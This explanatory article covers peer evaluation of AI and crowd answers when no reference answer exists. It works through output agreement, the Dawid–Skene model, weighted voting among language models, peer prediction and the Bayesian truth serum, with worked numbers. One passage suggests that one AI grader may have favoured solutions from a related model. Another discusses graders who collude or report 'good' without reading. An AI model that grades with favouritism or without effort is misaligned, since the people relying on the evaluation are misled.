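# Peer evaluation of AI and crowd answers when no reference answer exists

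## What is peer evaluation, and when is there no reference answer?

Peer evaluation means judging an answer, or the person or AI model that graded it, by comparing what several parties say about the same question. People use it when they have no reference answer, which is an answer that everyone accepts as correct and can mark the others against. Many authors call the reference answer the ground truth. Journal editors use peer evaluation when they send a manuscript to two referees, and websites use it when they collect star ratings for restaurants. AI developers use it because their models write more than people have time to check, and some of that writing concerns questions that no one has settled.

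A grader is any person or model that reports a judgement of an answer. Relying on graders alone is risky because several of them can agree on a wrong judgement. Also, if a grader's pay, marks or reputation depend on agreeing with the others, the grader has a reason to agree regardless of the answer.

### Why a reference answer may be missing

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), an early paper on paying for honest feedback, lists several circumstances in which there is no usable reference answer. Some matters, such as the "quality" of a product, are subjective and have no objective outcome. Some facts are private, such as how often a product breaks down, which only its owners know. Some outcomes come too late to be used to reward a report made today. An outcome can also depend on the reports themselves. For example, an admissions committee member who can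 veto a candidate can always make the decision match her rating by giving a negative one.

Two other reasons for having no reference answer are important in grading AI: checking may be too expensive, and the question may be too hard for any available expert.

How much outside help a grading scheme can get depends on which of these reasons applies. If checking is only expensive, someone can pay to check a sample. If the outcome is late, answers can be graded once it is known. For example, *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a benchmark for AI research systems, includes problems that have no authoritative answer at the start, and later events show how well a system did. If the question is a matter of taste, neither money nor time will supply an answer to check against.

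In crowd labelling, reference answers are missing because of their cost. In 2003 software could not reliably tell what a picture contained, and paying people to label the pictures on the web was far too expensive. Von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* described a way round this, the ESP Game. Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same picture and score points once both have typed the same word. In four months 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. There was no list of correct labels, so the only check was that two strangers had typed the same word. The labels that passed this check were typically good descriptions.

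Student peer grading adds some subjectivity. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) studied two runs of a human–computer interaction course on the online teaching platform Coursera. The 7,240 students submitted 13,972 pieces of work and gave one another 63,199 grades, while staff graded only three to five submissions per assignment. A student's score was the median of four classmates' grades. By one estimate, 43% of submissions received a score more than ten percentage points away from a staff grade. About 160 students had also graded the few submissions that staff marked. Where the student and staff grades differed, Piech and colleagues blamed ambiguities in the marking guide and took the students' average, rather than the staff grade, as the true grade.

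In AI evaluation, a reference answer may not exist because nobody has solved the problem. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics from the research literature, including Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. Seven AI models each submitted a solution to every problem, and four of those models then graded all the submissions, each working alone. For GPT-6-Astra, the strongest solver, the four graders counted 15, 13, 9 and 9 problems solved. Nobody can tell from these numbers which count is right. Li and colleagues note that the graders may share errors, and that their agreement gives no estimate of how often they accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one.

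*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange forums and used AI graders to screen AI answers to them. The screening was designed to be strict, and answers to 144 questions passed. People were able to check 91 of these and found 10 correct, or about eight wrong answers for every right one. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Three tasks that look alike

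People use peer reports to estimate the right answer, to score whoever made the reports, and to rank AI systems. A method that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, distinguish estimating from scoring in the classroom. Estimating an essay's grade from classmates' reports is mainly a problem of combining noisy numbers. Scoring each student on the quality of their grading, which they call meta-grading, is much more a problem of incentives, because the student's own reports directly determine the score. Fairness is also a greater concern in meta-grading. A scheme that is right on average may still be unfair to individuals, since an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not equivalent to a B.

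A ranking may be correct even when many judgments of single answers are unreliable. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) takes models three at a time, has each one judge the other two, and tries to identify only the weakest of the three. Repeating this over many triplets gives a full ranking.

The results of Li and colleagues bear on all three tasks, but more clearly on some than on others. All four graders passed eight of GPT-6-Astra's 82 solutions, some but not all passed another seven, and none passed the remaining 67. The quality of the graders is harder to judge. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 22 solutions from the two OpenAI models (itself and GPT-6-Astra) and only 8 from the five others, whereas each of the other three graders passed more solutions from those five than from the OpenAI pair. GPT-5.6-Sol may have favoured a related model, or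 it may have been better at spotting flawed proofs; the counts are consistent with either explanation. The ranking is the most stable of the three results, at least at the top, since every grader put GPT-6-Astra first. The order below it varies from grader to grader.

### Two graders and one answer

Suppose that 90% of an AI system's answers are good. Two graders look at each answer, and each forms the right impression of it 80% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad.

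A grader's signal is what they privately conclude from looking at the answer, and their report is what they then say. For example, an eBay buyer who had a bad experience but leaves a kind rating has the signal "bad" and reports "good".

We assume that the two graders' mistakes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the truth about an answer, knowing one grader's mistake doesn't help predict the other's. Their signals still tend to be correlated, because both graders judge the same answer. The assumption rules out any further link, such as a flawed textbook that both have studied, and it may well fail for AI models trained on similar text.

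Both graders see "good" if the answer is good and both are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, or if the answer is bad and both are wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The total is 0.58. The probability that both see "bad" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.10. Each of the two cases where they disagree has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 + 0.016 = 0.16.

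| | Second grader sees "good" | Second grader sees "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader sees "good"** | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| **First grader sees "bad"** | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| **Total** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Bad answers are so rare in this example that an answer with a single "bad" signal still has a 69% chance of being good (0.18/0.26). Two "bad" signals on the same answer raise the chance that it is bad from 10% to 64% (0.064/0.10). Finding the bad answers therefore requires both graders to report what they saw, without first adjusting it for how good the system usually is.

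Mutual information measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An honest report here has 0.83 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the other grader's honest report removes about 0.02 bits. That reduction is small, but it would be zero if either grader always gave the same report.

### Why paying for agreement fails

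The simplest way to reward the two graders is to give each a point whenever its report matches its peer's. This rule, called output agreement, is the principle of the ESP Game. It needs no reference answer and hardly any arithmetic, but in the two-grader example it gives graders an incentive to lie.

If a grader has just seen "bad" and expects the peer to report honestly, the table gives a 38% chance (0.10/0.26) that the peer saw "bad" too. The other 62% of the time the peer will say "good", so a grader rewarded for matching will report "good" despite having seen "bad". Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of spotless reputation still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if she is rewarded for matching, she will keep the complaint to herself.

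Across all answers, two honest graders agree 68% of the time (0.58 + 0.10). A grader who always says "good" without reading the answers agrees with an honest peer 74% of the time. If both graders do this, they agree every time.

In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium when no participant gains by deviating alone. Honest reporting by both graders is not an equilibrium under output agreement, because either one gains by switching to always reporting "good". Both graders always reporting "good" is an equilibrium, because a grader who switched to honest reporting alone would lower their agreement from 100% to 74%. This equilibrium is uninformative, meaning that the reports carry no information about the answers. The graders would score just as high if both always reported "bad", even though 90% of the system's answers are good.

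Output agreement rewards honesty if, whatever a grader sees, the peer is more likely to have seen the same thing than any given alternative (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*). Let *q* be the graders' accuracy and *p* the share of good answers. The chance that both graders see "bad", minus the chance that the first sees "bad" and the second sees "good", is (2*q* − 1)(*q* − *p*). When most answers are good and graders do better than a coin toss, the condition holds only if *q* is larger than *p*, meaning that the graders are right more often than the AI system. Graders who are 80% accurate fall short if 90% of the answers are good. As the system improves, graders need to be more accurate to meet the condition, and the expected reward for reporting an error falls.

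A reference answer would not fix this by itself. If each correct verdict scored one point, always reporting "good" would still get a higher score (90% correct) than reporting honestly (80%). Counting matches is a poor measure of information whenever one verdict is much more common than the other.

The ESP Game showed a milder form of the problem. Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw that players might all agree to type "a" for every picture, and defended against it with random pairing, recorded partners and "taboo" words, which are banned because earlier pairs have already matched on them. Players still drifted towards safe words. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) wrote a program that guesses the next word from the taboo words alone, without looking at the picture. It matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word.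 The labels were predictable, though not wrong. For example, 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that output agreement elicits only what both players know and know that the other knows. A player who recognises a woodcock will type "bird", because the partner may not know what a woodcock is. The mechanism therefore does not elicit the expert's extra knowledge, which is the valuable part when grading difficult AI answers. A grader who spots a subtle error loses points by mentioning it. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme without verification can do much better unless it assumes something about how the participants' information is related, and that uninformative equilibria are almost impossible to avoid.

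*Mechanical TA 2* (2021), which describes a peer-grading system, points out that students can give all submissions very high grades to avoid reading them. In *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (2022), Zarkoob and d'Eon build their statistical model around students who report grades near the class average without doing the work.

In the two-grader table, a grader expects the peer to see "bad" 26% of the time before looking at an answer, and 38% of the time after seeing "bad". The peer is still more likely to report "good", but the forecast has changed, and a payment can depend on the forecast. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that stating one's true belief gives the highest expected score. One such rule gives a score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Someone who believes that the chance of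 rain is 70% expects a score of −0.61 for reporting 70% and −0.76 for reporting 90%. Peer prediction, the family of payment rules that Miller and colleagues founded, scores a grader on how well their report helps predict the peer's report, so an honest "bad" can score higher than a false "good", even though "good" is more likely to match.

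## How can the right answer be estimated from graders who disagree?

Even honest graders disagree, and the usual way to combine their reports into one verdict is a majority vote. Suppose three graders each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such graders, the figure rises to 94.2%.

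Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 generalises this result. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter independently has the same probability of choosing the correct one. If that probability is above one half, a larger (odd) number of voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, when three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

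A majority vote does not account for how common good answers are. In the earlier example, 90% of an AI system's answers are good and each grader is right 80% of the time. With three graders, 10,000 answers would on average divide as follows.

| Reports | Answers | Actually good | Actually bad | Chance that the answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three "good" | 4,616 | 4,608 | 8 | 99.8% |
| Two "good", one "bad" | 3,552 | 3,456 | 96 | 97.3% |
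| One "good", two "bad" | 1,248 | 864 | 384 | 69.2% |
| Three "bad" | 584 | 72 | 512 | 12.3% |

An answer with two "bad" reports and one "good" is still 69% likely to be good, so the majority is probably wrong. The probability that an answer is good and receives these three reports is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0288. For a bad answer, it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128, and 0.0288 is 69% of the sum of the two.

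The majority rejects 1,832 answers here, and 936 of them are good. Rejecting an answer only when all three graders say "bad" gives the right verdict 94.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the majority. However, it lets through 488 of the 1,000 bad answers, compared with 104 for the majority. Someone screening for dangerous errors might well prefer the majority's verdicts, even though more of them are wrong.

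### The Dawid–Skene model

The calculation above used the graders' accuracy and the share of good answers, which nobody knows in advance without reference answers. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate both from the reports alone in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They applied their method to medicine, where records of the same patient can conflict and the patient's true response may be unavailable.

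The model assumes each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each grader has a table of error rates, often called a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of every possible report for every possible true label. With the labels "good" and "bad", the table needs only two numbers, the rate at which the grader recognises good answers and the rate at which they recognise bad ones. These rates can differ, so the model can represent a lenient grader who passes nearly everything. The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true label, the probability of a set of reports is the product of the individual graders' probabilities.

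If we knew the labels, we could work out the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable labels as in the table above. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and count how often each grader gave each report for each label. Also count how common each label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
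4. Return to step 2, now counting each item fractionally (an item that is 70% likely to be good counts as 0.7 of a good answer), and continue until the numbers settle.

This is an instance of expectation–maximisation, or EM, a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

Using only the reports on the same 10,000 answers, the majority vote labels 8,168 good and 1,832 bad. Each grader reported "good" for 6,984 of the answers labelled good (85.5%) and "bad" for 1,416 of those labelled bad (77.3%). For an answer with two "bad" reports and one "good", step 3 compares 0.817 × 0.855 × 0.145 × 0.145 = 0.0147 for "good" with 0.183 × 0.227 × 0.773 × 0.773 = 0.0248 for "bad". The answer therefore has a 37% chance of being good, although the majority vote labelled it bad. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and here the chance rises to 45% in the second round,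 50% in the fourth and 69% after enough further rounds.

*Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), which applies the model to software that detects seizures, points out that EM finds a local maximum of the likelihood. This means that no small change to the estimates would fit the reports better, but a quite different set of estimates might.

### Why agreement reveals accuracy

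Graders' reports alone can reveal who is accurate. In the simplest case, each grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *x* and *y*, they agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). A grader's *edge* is twice their accuracy minus one, so it is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect grader. Twice the agreement rate, minus one, then equals the product of the two graders' edges.

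If graders A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Two graders' agreement rate would not be enough to determine how accurate each one is. Two graders with 80% accuracy would agree 68% of the time, but so would a perfect grader and one who is right 68% of the time. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) gives the number of unknowns in the full Dawid–Skene model as (*JK* + 1)(*K* − 1) for *J* graders and *K* labels. With two labels, two graders give five unknowns but only three independent frequencies from their joint reports. Three graders give seven of each.

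*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that when the algorithm appeared in 1979, nobody understood when the graders' reports would determine the model. Researchers have since found sufficient conditions, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews. These require at least three graders to label enough of the same items, and their error tables to be non-singular. With two labels, a grader's table is non-singular if their reports depend at least somewhat on the truth, so someone who always says "good" fails this condition.

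The model needs more data when there are more labels. With five graders and ten labels, it has 459 unknowns, and some of these are error rates for labels that hardly ever occur. *TrueLabel + Confusions* therefore proposes keeping a separate table of error rates for each grader but pulling the estimates towards a common pattern.

### Shared errors and swapped labels

The arithmetic fails badly when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time and always give the same report, as two copies of one AI model might. A agrees with each of them 66% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. The formula then estimates A's accuracy at 66% and B's and C's at 100%. More answers from the same three graders would reduce the random error in these estimates but would not correct them.

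Graders' errors can be dependent even when nobody copies, because graders all tend to fail on the harder questions. GLAD, an extension of the Dawid–Skene model, addresses this by giving each grader an ability *α* and each item an easiness *β*. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability of a correct label as 1/(1 + e^(−*αβ*)). A grader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. The model accounts for items on which everyone is close to guessing, but not for a misconception that leads several graders to the same wrong answer.

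Even when graders make independent errors, their reports always fit more than one description of the answers and graders. In the example, the square of A's edge was 0.64, so the edge could be 0.8 or −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. Similarly, a system with 90% good answers and graders who are right 80% of the time produces the same reports as one with 10% good answers and graders who are right 20% of the time. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout turns one description into the other, so collecting more reports can't show which is correct. With more than two labels, any reordering of the labels has the same effect.

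People usually choose between the correct solution and the swapped one by assuming that most graders are better than chance. Starting the algorithm from a majority vote builds in this assumption. If most graders are worse than chance, as may happen with trick questions, the algorithm tends to settle on the swapped solution, rating the worst graders highest and treating the few good ones as unreliable.

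Outside information can instead settle which label is which. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI system looks at several views of a microscope slide and votes on which organ the tissue came from. The method starts from a separate estimate, made from a scan of the slide, which ties each row of the error table to a particular organ. It then recovered the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without using any labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to just two language models that classified how programmers had used AI. It started from 400 human labels and a built-in expectation that the models were mostly right. This extra information was essential because the reports of two graders could not have determined the error rates by themselves.

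### Weighting the votes of language models

When several language models answer the same multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the majority answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two rules that weight the models differently.

Ai and colleagues' Optimal Weight rule assumes we know how often each model is right. It shuffles the options so that the correct one is equally likely to be in any position, gives each model a weight, and picks the option with the largest total weight. For a model with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options, the weight is the natural logarithm of (*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*). On two-option questions, accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% give weights of 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The 90% model outvotes the 80% and 60% models together, but loses narrowly to the 80% and 70% models. A model that guesses at random gets a weight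 of zero. Ai and colleagues prove that, if the models' errors are conditionally independent, no other way of combining the answers is right more often. They extend the proof to questions of varying difficulty.

If all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote. It would then reject the answer with two "bad" reports and one "good", because shuffling the options discards the fact that 90% of answers are good. The rule suits questions whose options have no fixed meaning, such as "A" and "B", better than verdicts of "good" and "bad". A separate reason to keep to a majority vote is that it has the smallest worst-case regret once experts choose erratically enough, as Huang, Xia and Kong show in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*.

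The Inverse Surprising Popularity rule adapts the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that more people give than the crowd predicts. It works without knowing how accurate each model is, because it uses how often the models agree with one another, which anyone can measure by giving them many questions. For each option, Ai and colleagues take the number of votes and subtract the number that would be predicted if every model had given a different answer from the one it gave. The option with the largest difference wins.

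For two options, this method is a weighted vote. A model's weight is 1 plus the average of (2 × agreement rate − 1) across the other models. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess at random. The reliable models always agree with each other and agree with the guessers half the time, so each has a weight of 1 + (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1.33. Each guesser has a weight of 1. If both guessers choose the wrong option, a majority vote is tied, but the weighted vote is 2.67 to 2 for the correct one. Because the weights depend on agreement, the method would also give extra weight to models that agree because they make the same mistakes.

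Optimal Weight still requires each model's accuracy, which Ai and colleagues estimate without labels in two ways, called OW-L and OW-I. OW-L finds the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates, much like the three-grader calculation above. OW-I treats the answers chosen by Inverse Surprising Popularity as correct and counts how often each model matches them. Both methods assume that every model does at least as well as random guessing, which rules out the swapped solution.

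### How much the weights help

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets: 56,380 pairs of AI responses from UltraFeedback, where the task was to predict the preferred response; 109,820 four-option questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU; and 11,785 cases from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. For ARMMAN, the models predicted whether a woman would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds. The researchers used the reference answers only to score the results. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the strongest four were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

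| Accuracy with the four strongest models | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

Optimal Weight gained 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over the majority vote. The gains were small partly because all four models often gave the same answer, in which case no weighting can change the result. The models differed on only 31% of the MMLU questions, and on those questions the gain was 3.4 points. The Dawid–Skene method already achieves about half to three quarters of Optimal Weight's improvement. On MMLU, the best single model beat every way of combining the four, but identifying it requires reference answers.

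Weights matter more when the models differ widely in quality. Ai and colleagues also tested all 16 teams formed by picking a strong or a weak model from each of the four families. Across the three datasets, OW-L beat the majority vote in 47 of the 48 cases, and OW-I and Inverse Surprising Popularity each beat it in 46. The largest gain was 14.2 points, on ARMMAN, where a team of Phi-4 and three weak models scored 84.3% with OW-L and 70.1% with the majority vote.

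The estimated accuracies can be fragile. With that same team, OW-I scored 68.5%, below the majority vote, even though it uses the same formula for the weights and differs only in how it estimates accuracy. Ai and colleagues describe the two estimates as consistent with each other and say that both consistently beat Dawid–Skene. This is true for most of their results, but on ARMMAN each loses to Dawid–Skene with at least one team. Someone without reference answers would have had no direct way to tell whether they were getting 84.3% or 68.5%.

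Adding weak models also lowered accuracy. Optimal Weight scored 72.4% on UltraFeedback and about 88.6% on MMLU with all eight models, compared with 73.7% and 90.4% with the strongest four. If the models' errors were independent and the accuracies used to set the weights were correct, adding models could not lower accuracy on average, because the rule would give weak ones little weight. At least one of these conditions must have been false.

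Ai and colleagues also tested the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 18.7% and Optimal Weight on 24.8%. Better weights recovered some correct answers that only a minority of models gave, but even Optimal Weight was wrong on about three quarters of the questions. Weighting cannot in general correct errors that models share.

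Both rules also need a fixed list of options. For open-ended questions, *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the Dawid–Skene model to use the probabilities that language models assign to their answers. The extended model accounts for relationships in meaning between differently worded answers, and estimates both how reliable each language model is and whether the answers are true. On three question-answering datasets, it was better than existing methods at identifying true answers and at declining to give false ones.

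## How can an honest answer to a single question be rewarded?

If graders have a reason to hide what they saw, as they do under output agreement, no method of combining their reports can recover it. Peer prediction changes the payment so that graders do better by reporting honestly, even when they judge only one answer.

### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller and colleagues treat each report as a forecast of what someone else will report. The designer, meaning whoever runs the scheme, scores each grader in three steps:

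1. Choose another grader as the peer.
2. Convert the grader's report into a forecast of the peer's report. In the two-grader example, "bad" becomes a 38% chance that the peer reports "bad", and "good" becomes a 22% chance.
3. Score this forecast against the peer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

The graders only have to say "good" or "bad", because the designer calculates the scores. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the peer's actual report, there are four possible scores.

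| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader reports "good"** | −0.24 | −1.53 |
| **Grader reports "bad"** | −0.49 | −0.96 |

A grader who has seen "bad" believes there is a 61.5% chance that an honest peer will report "good" and a 38.5% chance of "bad". Honesty therefore has an expected score of 0.615 × (−0.49) + 0.385 × (−0.96) = −0.67. Lying has an expected score of 0.615 × (−0.24) + 0.385 × (−1.53) = −0.74. A grader who has seen "good" expects −0.52 from honesty and −0.59 from lying.

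The rule works because it gives a larger reward for matching the peer on the rarer report. By reporting "bad" rather than "good", a grader gains 0.58 if the peer reports "bad" and loses 0.24 if the peer reports "good". Reporting "bad" is therefore the better choice whenever the peer has more than a 30% chance of doing so. A grader who saw "bad" puts that chance at 38%, and one who saw "good" puts it at 22%, so both do best by reporting what they saw.

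In the general proof, an honest report leads the designer to forecast exactly what the grader believes, and a proper scoring rule rewards that forecast. The only other requirement is that different signals lead to different forecasts, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

The designer can multiply all the scores by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing which report is best. Multiplying them can make careful work worthwhile. If the peer is honest, an honest grader averages −0.56, while one who always says "good" without reading the answers averages −0.58. The difference before rounding is 0.019 points, so if reading an answer takes 10 cents' worth of effort, a point must be worth at least about $5.30. If the designer also adds 1.53 to every score so that nobody ever loses money, an honest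 grader earns about $5 per answer.

For three or more graders, Miller and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement that subtracts another grader's score from each grader's own. The payments then add up to zero, but some graders lose money on some answers.

### Why honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium

Honest reporting by both graders is an equilibrium under this rule, but so is both always reporting "good". Each grader then scores −0.24 on every answer, and one who switched to "bad" would score −0.49. Honest graders average −0.56, so both score higher by agreeing to say "good". Both always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, in which each scores −0.96.

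Miller and colleagues acknowledge that graders could collude for higher payments, but point out that this can't raise everyone's pay if the payments add up to zero. Graders who all say "good" would still avoid the effort of reading. A designer can also compare reports across several questions to detect graders who always say the same thing.

### Why the designer must know what graders expect

The method's second step uses the probabilities in the two-grader table, which depend on the share of good answers and the graders' accuracy. The designer and all the graders must hold the same beliefs about these probabilities, known as a common prior.

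If the designer has the wrong prior, lying can earn a higher expected score than honesty. Suppose the designer thinks that half of the answers are good, while the graders know that 90% are. The designer then converts a report of "bad" into a 68% chance that the peer also reports "bad", and a report of "good" into a 32% chance that the peer reports "bad". A grader who saw "bad" now expects a score of −0.85 for reporting "bad" and −0.68 for reporting "good". Matching on "bad" now earns the same score as matching on "good", so the rule reduces to output agreement.

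Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), object that this is circular. Past ratings give the right prior only if people rated honestly without the payment rule, and in that case the designer doesn't need the rule. The objection is weaker if the designer can pay for a few ratings from trusted raters, but that brings back some of the outside checking the method was meant to avoid.

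Witkowski and Parkes propose asking each grader for two forecasts of the peer's report, one before seeing the answer and one after. A grader in the example would first put the chance that the peer reports "bad" at 26% and then raise it to 38%, and the rise shows that the grader saw "bad". Neither the designer nor the other graders need to know this grader's prior. The method works only when there are two possible signals and the designer can get the first forecast before the grader sees the answer. A journal could ask referees for a forecast after showing them the title and abstract, but a pollster can't reach people before they have formed their opinions.

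Graders may also know something about their peers that the designer doesn't. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who has some idea of what computer scientists will think of a proposal. If her peer may be a computer scientist, she can gain by reporting the opinion she expects a computer scientist to have instead of her own. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view.

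### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a way to reward honesty when the designer doesn't know the prior. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The scoring rule favours answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

For each answer *k*, let *f*ₖ be the share of respondents who give it, and let *g*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (for *n* predictions, the *n*th root of their product). Let *y*ₖ be the prediction made by the respondent being scored. A respondent who gives answer *k* receives two scores:

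- **Information score:** ln(*f*ₖ / *g*ₖ)
- **Prediction score:** the sum, over all possible answers *j*, of *f*ⱼ × ln(*y*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ)

The total score is the information score plus *w* times the prediction score, where the designer chooses the positive weight *w*. The information score is positive when the respondent's answer is more common than predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

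Suppose a large crowd of graders, each like the two in the example, judges a single answer. Those who see "bad" predict that 38% of the crowd will report "bad", and those who see "good" predict 22%. If everyone is honest, the information scores are as follows.

| | Share reporting "bad" | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The answer is good** | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | +0.07 |
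| **The answer is bad** | 80% | 34% | +0.85 | −1.17 |

A grader who saw "bad" still thinks there is a 69% chance that the answer is good. The grader's expected information score is 0.69 × (−0.19) + 0.31 × 0.85 = +0.13 for honestly reporting "bad" and 0.69 × 0.07 + 0.31 × (−1.17) = −0.31 for falsely reporting "good". In a large crowd, one person's report has almost no effect on the shares, so lying doesn't improve the prediction score either.

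Honest answers can be rewarded because people's own signals affect what they expect of others. A grader who saw "bad" expects 38% of the crowd to agree, which is more than the crowd as a whole predicts. This grader therefore thinks others underestimate how common "bad" will be, which makes "bad" a good answer to give. The argument applies even to graders who expect to be in the minority, as this one does.

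The respondents must still share a prior, although the designer doesn't have to know it. Their signals must also be conditionally independent, and the crowd must be large. The size needed depends on the prior, so a designer who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether the crowd is big enough.

The truth serum also removes the advantage of everyone giving the same answer regardless of quality. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, prove that a large group can't raise its average information score above the honest level by having everyone follow another reporting rule. Honest graders in the example average +0.06 on information. But when the weight *w* is 1, the total scores always add up to zero, so an honest crowd averages no more than one that always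 says "good". When *w* is one half, the honest crowd averages +0.03.

If all the graders report the opposite of what they saw, and predict accordingly, they score exactly as well as if they had all been honest. The Dawid–Skene model has the same swapped-label problem.

### A version for small groups

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows that the original truth serum can reward lying in a group of three. In its example, a product has a 70% chance of being good, and buyers have a good experience 80% of the time with a good product and 10% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who had a good experience expects a total score of −0.45 for saying so and +0.30 for lying.

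The failure comes from having so few reports. The small-group formula adds an imaginary report to the count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The calculated share is therefore only two thirds, even when the one other person in the comparison also had a good experience. That person predicted 76%, so the honest answer appears less common than expected.

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works for any group of three or more when there are only two possible answers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each grade the same answer as "good" or "bad". To score Ann's report, the designer starts with Ben's prediction of the share of graders who will say "bad". The designer raises this number if Ann says "bad" and lowers it if she says "good", either way by the distance from Ben's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The designer then uses the result as a forecast of Cal's report.

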